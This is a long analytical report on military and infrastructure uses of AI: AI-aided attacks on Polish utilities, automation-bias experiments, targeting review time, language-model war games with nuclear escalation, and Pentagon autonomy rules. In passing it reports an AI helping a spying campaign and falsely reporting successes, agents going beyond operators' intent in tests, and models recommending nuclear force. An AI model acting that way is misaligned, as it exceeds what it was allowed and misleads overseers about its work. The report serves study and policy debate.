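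Working faster would not have helped the hackers much in Poland. They may have had nine months in the larger plant's network, and they were stopped by software that reacted without waiting for a person. That software would have reacted just as quickly to a wiper that an AI agent had planned in an afternoon. Speed helps attackers more against defenders who rely on staff to notice and investigate warning signs.

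The argument that AI will increase the number of attackers rests largely on Monterrey, where someone with no apparent knowledge of industrial systems ended up trying to break into one. Many criminals already break into utilities' office networks to steal data or demand a ransom. If their AI tools start to identify the industrial systems, some of these criminals will try to break into those too. Most have little to gain from a blackout, however, and a state that wants to cause one can already hire specialists.

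AI could matter most by supplying specialist knowledge, but the evidence for this is the weakest. Dragos says that current models provide no new capabilities against industrial systems and that it has not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure by themselves. Claude Mythos Preview got through the British government's simulated industrial plant, but a real plant has its own layout, old equipment and local practices, which no model can learn from general texts.

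Stolen documents could fill some of that gap. In the Polish campaign, the hackers searched for files and emails about control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks. A language model could read thousands of such documents and explain how a plant works, much as Claude reportedly sorted stolen data for the Chinese spying campaign. There is no evidence that anyone did this in Poland. If hackers start doing it, they may need less than the months of study that preceded attacks like Stuxnet, although they would still need to test whether the model's description of the plant was correct.

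AI might also help attackers hit many sites at once. Dragos says the hackers' access in Poland could have had operational effects if they had known particular sites better or reached many more of them at once. It notes that small wind and solar sites often have the same set-up, which makes an attack easy to repeat. An ordinary script is enough for identical sites, so AI would help more where sites differ, because an agent can adapt its approach to each one.

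### How operators and defenders respond

Defenders mostly reply that familiar precautions still work. The Monterrey intruder failed to get past a password, and the hackers in Poland got into many devices because the owners had never changed the factory passwords. CERT Polska advises operators to change these passwords, treat private mobile networks as no safer than the internet, and monitor traffic between those networks and their industrial systems. The Polish attacks also prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to warn British utilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*.

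Dragos agrees about the basics but argues that keeping intruders out will become less effective as models improve, so operators also need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and Netresec works in the same business. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* says many industrial systems are now well protected at the edge of the network, but operators are only beginning to watch what happens inside. Its author says he has recommended monitoring for more than 15 years. The advice is self-interested, but it fits the smaller Polish plant, where the hackers went unnoticed for 11 days.

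The owners of small sites may not be able to afford some standard security precautions. Dragos points out that wind and solar farms run on tight margins and that many are too small to be covered by the security rules for large power stations. ESET warns that another standard precaution, separating industrial systems from the office network, can leave defenders with less information about what an intruder is doing.

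Operators also have to choose between restoring service and preserving evidence. Staff at the smaller Polish plant reset the controllers and reloaded them from backups, which shortened the midwinter stoppage. Doing so also erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not recover.

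## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

When critics question targeting software, most armed forces reply that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on how often that person notices the software's errors. Researchers have measured this by giving people a task, advice from a machine and a chance to change their answer. They look for automation bias, which leads people to accept wrong advice, and algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject correct advice.

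Both mistakes have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and its crews relied on the automated settings by default. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

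### Two experiments on the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hard to see, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

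People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

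In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to play a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was useless. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

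When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot disagreed half the time, and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so overall accuracy must have fallen to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. A version that only displayed its verdict in a text box still produced reversals in 65.1% of cases, so the effect did not require a friendly face.

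The participants' deference was partly excusable, because they got no feedback that could have revealed the robot was guessing, and on average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their results do not show how much of this deference is specific to machines.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets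 and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

Cadets therefore seem to accept bad advice about half as often as the public does. It is less certain that their training is the reason, because they volunteered for course credit and took the test three years later.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make too little trust the far more common mistake. This figure is probably inflated. About half of the recommendations were correct, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, and that the public followed correct advice less often than wrong advice. The count probably includes rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

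An experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) provides better evidence of too little trust. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, though they caution that this is a single study with clear limitations. Their result is compatible with Holbrook's, since people can defer too much to a machine and still defer more to a human.

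*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had known their adviser for longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 48% of cadets changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured the adviser's influence rather than cadets' errors. Only 21 cadets had a human adviser, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human.

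Research on serving personnel has mostly asked about their attitudes. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that US service members doubt the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major rival. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affects their trust in AI. An officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still approve a machine's recommendation during a night shift. No published experiment seems to have given serving targeting staff a mix of good and bad recommendations and counted how many bad ones they caught.

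The results for lay people only partly apply to such staff. The West Point study suggests that trained people accept fewer bad recommendations, so they would probably reverse their decisions less often than Holbrook's participants did. But the aircraft test took cadets about 12 minutes, and its adviser was often wrong. Staff who use software for months and find it nearly always right may stop looking for errors. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

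The aircraft test also can't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning. Some staff reportedly made this kind of error before the strike on the school in Minab.

### How long a reviewer has

Twenty people checking Maven's 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 72 seconds for each only if all of them were on duty at once. In three shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time, and they would have 25 seconds for each. The table shows how the time changes with staff and tempo. The last column uses the rate at which US forces hit targets on the first day of the Iran war.

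| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 an hour | 250 an hour | 42 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 seconds | 1 minute 41 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 72 seconds | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |

Requiring two people to check each target separately would halve all these times.

Armies do not seem to publish how long particular checks take, so these are rough estimates of what a reviewer could do in each of these times. In 25 seconds, a reviewer can read the label and glance at the picture. One Israeli officer described checks of about 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. In 72 seconds, the reviewer might also compare the coordinates with a no-strike list, but could not wait for a translator. A scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, gives a hypothetical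 commander 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from an ally's model. Five to ten minutes might be enough to open a recent satellite image and compare it with the database entry. Watching a building to learn who uses it takes hours or days.

Reviewers can spend more time on hard recommendations than on easy ones. If 20 people each had an hour and spent 30 seconds on each of 900 easy cases, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if they can tell which cases are hard. Staff had high confidence in the Minab site's military label, so the site would probably have been among the 900.

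### Ways to improve the check

**Training** has the most support, although none of these studies assigned people to training at random. Besides the results for cadets, Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70%. But a short course could backfire, because people who knew a little about AI relied on it most.

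Software could also **show how uncertain it is**. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Trained staff may pay attention to such labels, but the labels help only if they are accurate. General warnings are less useful, since Holbrook's robot told participants it could make mistakes and most still deferred to it. Explanations can also have an unwanted effect. In the Carnegie experiment, more detailed information removed the preference for human sources, which is an improvement only if the software deserves equal trust.

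The argument for checking a second, independent source is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a separate radar would repeat the software's mistake only one time in five, checking it would stop 80% of such errors, provided the software had not already used the radar data.

Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that armed forces should limit their tempo to leave time for deliberation, but offers no experimental evidence. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds differed from the easier ones in both time pressure and how much of the aircraft was visible, so time may not be the reason. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, and still usually deferred to the machine. The picture no longer showed the symbol, so they had nothing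 new to examine in the extra time. A slower tempo is likely to help only if reviewers use the time to obtain more evidence.

**Deliberate disagreement** means having a person or program argue against the recommendation. Tossell and colleagues tested something similar by giving cadets one piece of advice and then the opposite advice, which was to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer after the first advice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer. A counterargument can evidently undo the first adviser's influence, but the cadets may have followed whichever advice came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations at the same time.

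Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's answer, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot responded, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

### When an agent interprets the evidence

Participants in the aircraft and drone tests saw the pictures themselves, so they had some basis for disagreeing with the machine. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents can take that basis away. In one of her examples, a commander thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an agent which one. The agent chooses which sensors to use, resolves conflicts between them, and detects a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. It also decides when it has enough evidence and whether to ask a person for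 help. It then tells the commander which truck it chose and gives a reason.

Under Davidovic's modest standard, human judgment must be a meaningful part of the explanation for why a target was hit. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a similar failure, the "triage trap", in which the software removes the alternatives before the commander sees them. This differs from ordinary automation bias, where the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the software's choice.

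Davidovic considers two other places where human judgment might enter. The first is when developers design and test the agent, but she argues that the agent then sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans, so the developers' intentions no longer explain the result. The second is when staff monitor the agent as it works. She thinks it would process too much for anyone to follow without another agent, which would also have to interpret the evidence.

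Her argument is stronger on responsibility than on accuracy. Commanders have long relied on summaries by analysts who select and interpret evidence, and the police officer in her example is human. But when an analyst makes the selection, a person's judgment still explains the strike, and an investigator can ask that person to account for it. The argument also applies less to a system that lets reviewers open the original recordings, provided they have time and some idea of what might be missing. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents. There is no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's Lattice software, is built around one.

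Defenders of the software can reply that unaided people also make mistakes. Before the robot responded, Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% of trials in the laboratory and 35% online. A hypothetical agent that was wrong 10% of the time would do better even if its reviewer never caught an error. But the protection would then come entirely from the agent's accuracy, so an army would have to measure that accuracy and could not cite the reviewer as a safeguard.

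Davidovic's recommendations are compatible with this reply. She thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic and proposes that governments rely less on human judgment as the main safeguard. She recommends testing agents with the staff who will use them and building in some controls that no language model can reinterpret.

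## War games with language models

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation about one building endangers the people inside it, but a similar mistake in a crisis between nuclear powers could cause escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers study how AI might affect one by having language models play the leaders in war games.

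### How AI could worsen or calm a crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers, North and South, are moving troops towards their shared border. North's software scans satellite images and reports that South's mobile missile launchers have left their garages.

The report could be wrong, because the software may have mistaken lorries for launchers, or accurate but misleading, if the launchers are out on a routine exercise. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, adds that complex AI systems make it hard to tell enemy interference from an ordinary fault. North might therefore mistake a fault in its own software for the start of an attack.

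Speed makes such errors harder to correct. If North's generals can prepare a strike in minutes, they may press for a decision in minutes too. Kunertova warns that leaders short of time may rely more on output that an enemy has corrupted.

South also has a reason to hurry, because its launchers are safe only as long as North can't find them. If South believes that North's software can locate them all, it may fire them before it loses them, even if that belief is wrong.

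A machine could also attack something without orders. A drone might choose the wrong target, or an AI agent that North sent to spy on South's networks might go further than its operators intended, as agents have already done in tests. And if North's leaders ask a language model for options, it might tend to recommend force. The war games mostly test for this tendency.

The same software could also calm the crisis. Another satellite pass might show the launchers going back to their garages, and North's leaders would learn this hours sooner if software read the images at once. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If missiles would land 30 minutes after the first warning and staff need 20 minutes to check it, leaders have ten minutes to decide. If software cuts the check to five minutes, they have 25.

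This benefit depends on what leaders do with the extra time. In the first days of the Iran war, US commanders used faster preparation to strike more targets. A leader facing incoming missiles has a deadline set by the enemy, and so has more reason to use the extra minutes to think. None of the experiments below tested whether leaders would do so.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight simulated nations. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes it hard to design safeguards. The game had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

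*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on the model.

The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to each other, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. Later papers sometimes cite this study as showing that models are significantly more aggressive than experts, but its claim is only that they can be.

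### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 conventional steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out war, and ten nuclear steps from a veiled warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from -95 to 1,000, but the models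 saw only verbal descriptions.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne describes this as actual use, but the category seems to include every option from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats against the enemy's homeland. The rate of nuclear strikes may therefore be somewhat lower.

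No model ever chose a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time, so threats usually provoked more escalation.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne suggests that OpenAI trained the model to prefer restraint, but that time pressure can overcome this preference. That is possible, but the deadline games also had more frightening stories. In two of the four deadline scenarios, players read in the briefing that they faced annihilation or the overthrow of their government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

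All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games, once because Gemini deliberately chose it. The other two cases resulted from a rule meant to imitate accidents, which gave any nuclear step a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the rule escalated both to attacks on cities.

A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Claude's clean record may just reflect better luck. The objection has some force because Claude often threatened the enemy's cities, an option only two steps below all-out war. If jumps of one, two and three steps were equally likely, each of those threats had a 3 to 10% chance of ending in all-out war. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself.

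### What the rules rewarded

In each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but casualties were not part of the victory conditions.

Another rule gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons early. A threat against cities counted no more than a lesser threat until one side had used tactical nuclear weapons, so a player who wanted such threats to win much territory needed that to happen first.

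Some of the briefings also urged force. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but a player who understood these rules and believed these briefings would have had little reason to concede.

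The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. The games are therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

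### A test without a winner

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), working for CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a game they could win. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned crises and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to the text, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

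In a crisis, each model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. If each had a 10% chance of a nuclear threat, 96% of games would include one, close to the 100% that Payne found. The rules and briefings probably explain much of the remaining gap between 47% and 95%.

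Models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 that share was 42%. If two officers asked it the same question a minute apart, one could get a nuclear threat and the other a diplomatic note. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

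On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they were advising North Korea and in 10% when they were advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect, raising the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

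The researchers have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't tell whether 22% is a high rate of threatening nuclear force in crises. The fixed options also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed involved nuclear weapons.

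### One model, very different answers

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game with a single decision. The model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none. A launch wins the game at once, the other side cannot retaliate, and the prompt mentions neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of four languages, in situations where its side was losing, level or already winning.

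GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | No deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne | Deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | A launch wins and nobody can retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |

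These figures count different things, but that alone doesn't explain such a wide range. GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons seems to vary with the game. It launches nearly every time if the rules make a launch the winning move, and almost never if it has nothing to win.

The wording also matters a great deal for some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, Touchent gave the model an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to write out its analysis in English thus more than doubled the launch rate, though the conflict was the same.

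Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. That may be part of the reason, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also never launched in French when it was winning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

### From a game to a war

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between two models provides data about models and not about how people would fight. They also expect models to escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

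This is a good reason not to predict human wars from Payne's games. It is a weaker objection to using such games to test models that may advise people, because a defence ministry then needs to know how the model behaves. Payne uses the results for both purposes, and the second is easier to defend.

Even then, a game is a useful test only if it resembles the work the model will do. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches a strike in a board game might therefore decline to advise a real one. It might also behave differently in a ministry's own system, with different instructions and secret documents, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form its users will have. Their results apply only to the versions they tested.

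Like models, human players face no real stakes in a war game, but they can imagine losing their families, and many have careers that depend on their judgement. Payne suggests that fear may have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and that models may lack it. The games can't test whether a lack of fear makes models escalate, since a model could also escalate because the rules reward it.

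There is no evidence that any state lets a language model choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep that decision, and Payne writes that nobody proposes otherwise. The realistic danger is that a model's advice influences the people who decide. For that to cause a war, the model would have to tend to recommend force, the staff would have to pass its advice on, and a leader would have to follow it. The games test only the first step. People often defer to machines in experiments on targeting, but a president with advisers is in a very different position from a volunteer looking at pictures of aircraft. Researchers could test the later steps by giving teams of officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues list such work as still to be done.

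### How people respond to cyberattacks

Researchers have used human subjects to study whether cyber sabotage could lead to war. Kreps and Schneider, in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), surveyed Americans and found them less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack with the same effects. Kunertova cites the study to support the claim that cyberattacks have restrained escalation and even calmed crises. The survey can't support that claim, because its respondents were not leaders and had not been attacked.

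Attacks at machine speed would not necessarily change this finding. The respondents knew what had happened and who had done it, and a blackout would still be the result of a cyberattack if an AI agent caused it in ten minutes. But their reluctance only matters if people decide whether to retaliate. If a government let its software strike back automatically, the response would come before anyone had judged whether the damage justified it, or whether the intruder had been preparing an attack or only spying.

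In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a war game with 580 human players. They varied whether a country could hack its enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system could be hacked. Players who feared that hackers could disable their nuclear command did not rush to fire first. The greater danger came from players who were too confident in their ability to hack the enemy's system, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Weaknesses in their own systems also encouraged players to automate them or to authorise subordinates to act without further orders.

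AI could plausibly make both problems worse. During the Chinese spying campaign, Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, and a false report that an agent had disabled an enemy's missile command would create the kind of confidence that led players to attack. Faster intrusions would strengthen the argument for automation, because a commander might lose contact with the missiles before giving an order. Survey research that Payne cites suggests that automation could also tempt leaders by making their threats more credible, since they would have less power to back down.

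These are inferences, because neither study varied the speed of the attack. A new war game could vary it by giving some players news of an intrusion over five hours and others the same news over five minutes.

### Does an AI-enabled attack lower the nuclear threshold?

Kunertova argues that the likelihood of a nuclear response to an attack depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, and that using AI in the attack does not by itself change that likelihood. If a drone swarm destroys an airbase, the defender's loss is the same whether software or pilots steered the drones.

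The argument rests largely on a closed workshop in Washington, where policy experts and scholars considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region, fast and lethal, by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They generally ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, as the least escalatory, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and weapons such as lasers. They ranked a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse as the most escalatory, and considered it unacceptable over NATO territory.

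Kunertova's claim that the workshop "confirmed" that military AI is not escalatory is too strong. The participants gave their opinions on how NATO should respond, so the exercise provides little evidence of what Russia would do after a similar attack on its own forces. Kunertova describes no parallel scenario in which people piloted the drones. Without one, the workshop couldn't isolate the effect of AI.

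Other research suggests that the type of weapon sometimes matters as well as the damage. Kunertova also cites a war-game study by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which found that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on aircraft with crews. This can be reconciled with Kunertova's argument, because a defender can see whether an aircraft had a crew but often can't see whether AI chose the target, and so can respond only to the damage. In Poland, for example, investigators had to study the code before they could say that a language model had probably written part of a wiper.

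Kunertova's claim also concerns only deliberate responses. She agrees that AI's speed and opacity, and the flood of data it brings, can cause unintended escalation. To reduce that risk, she recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and authorise commanders to act without further orders when time is short.

The war game on nuclear command suggests caution about this advice, since it identified delegated authority as a possible route to accidental nuclear use. Kunertova, however, is writing about military responses in general, and a commander who must wait for 32 governments to agree may be unable to stop a drone attack. NATO could limit the danger by delegating authority only for measures such as jamming, which the workshop ranked among the least escalatory, and leaving decisions about missiles and bombs to political leaders.

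## The Pentagon's rules and its dispute with Anthropic

US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon governs them mainly through Directive 3000.09, an internal policy last revised in January 2023. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using inside Maven. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

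### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording has not changed since the first version in 2012.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "flexible", because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each target. A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour may have exercised enough judgment by deciding where, when and why to use force.

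The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. This includes weapons that a person supervising them can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area for military vehicles is autonomous.

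Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off or requests an operator's input if it can't. They also check that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

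Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text does not support this, since much of it concerns the approval of weapons that attack without further human input. The official may have been describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

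### What falls outside the directive

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, "cyberspace capabilities" and any system that is not a weapon system. The table applies the directive's definitions to the kinds of system in the earlier cases, as if US forces operated all of them.

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
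| Drone that searches an area and attacks military vehicles | Autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base | Supervised defence against objects | Exempt |
| Software that recommends targets to staff | Most likely not a weapon system | Outside the directive |
| AI agent that opens breakers in an enemy substation | Cyberspace capability | Outside the directive |

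The rules explicitly exclude network attacks, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out when the current version came out. The senior officials would have to approve a drone that chose which substation to bomb, but not an AI agent that chose which substation to switch off, even if both blacked out the same town.

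The status of targeting software under the directive is a little less clear. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a Pentagon dictionary, so a lawyer could argue that software that sends fire orders to a launcher is part of one. A program that only shows recommendations to staff is much harder to describe as a weapon.

The directive does cover software that identifies and prioritises targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon, so its requirements oddly depend on where the software runs. If a missile's computer ranks targets for its operator, developers must test it against an enemy who tries to deceive it and give it controls that trained operators can readily understand, but the directive requires neither if the same program runs on a computer at headquarters. Bringing such programs under the directive would add testing, but probably not the senior review, since a person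 still selects the target.

The senior review would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the targets, and the directive does not cover the outdated database or the software that used it.

### Revisions in 2026

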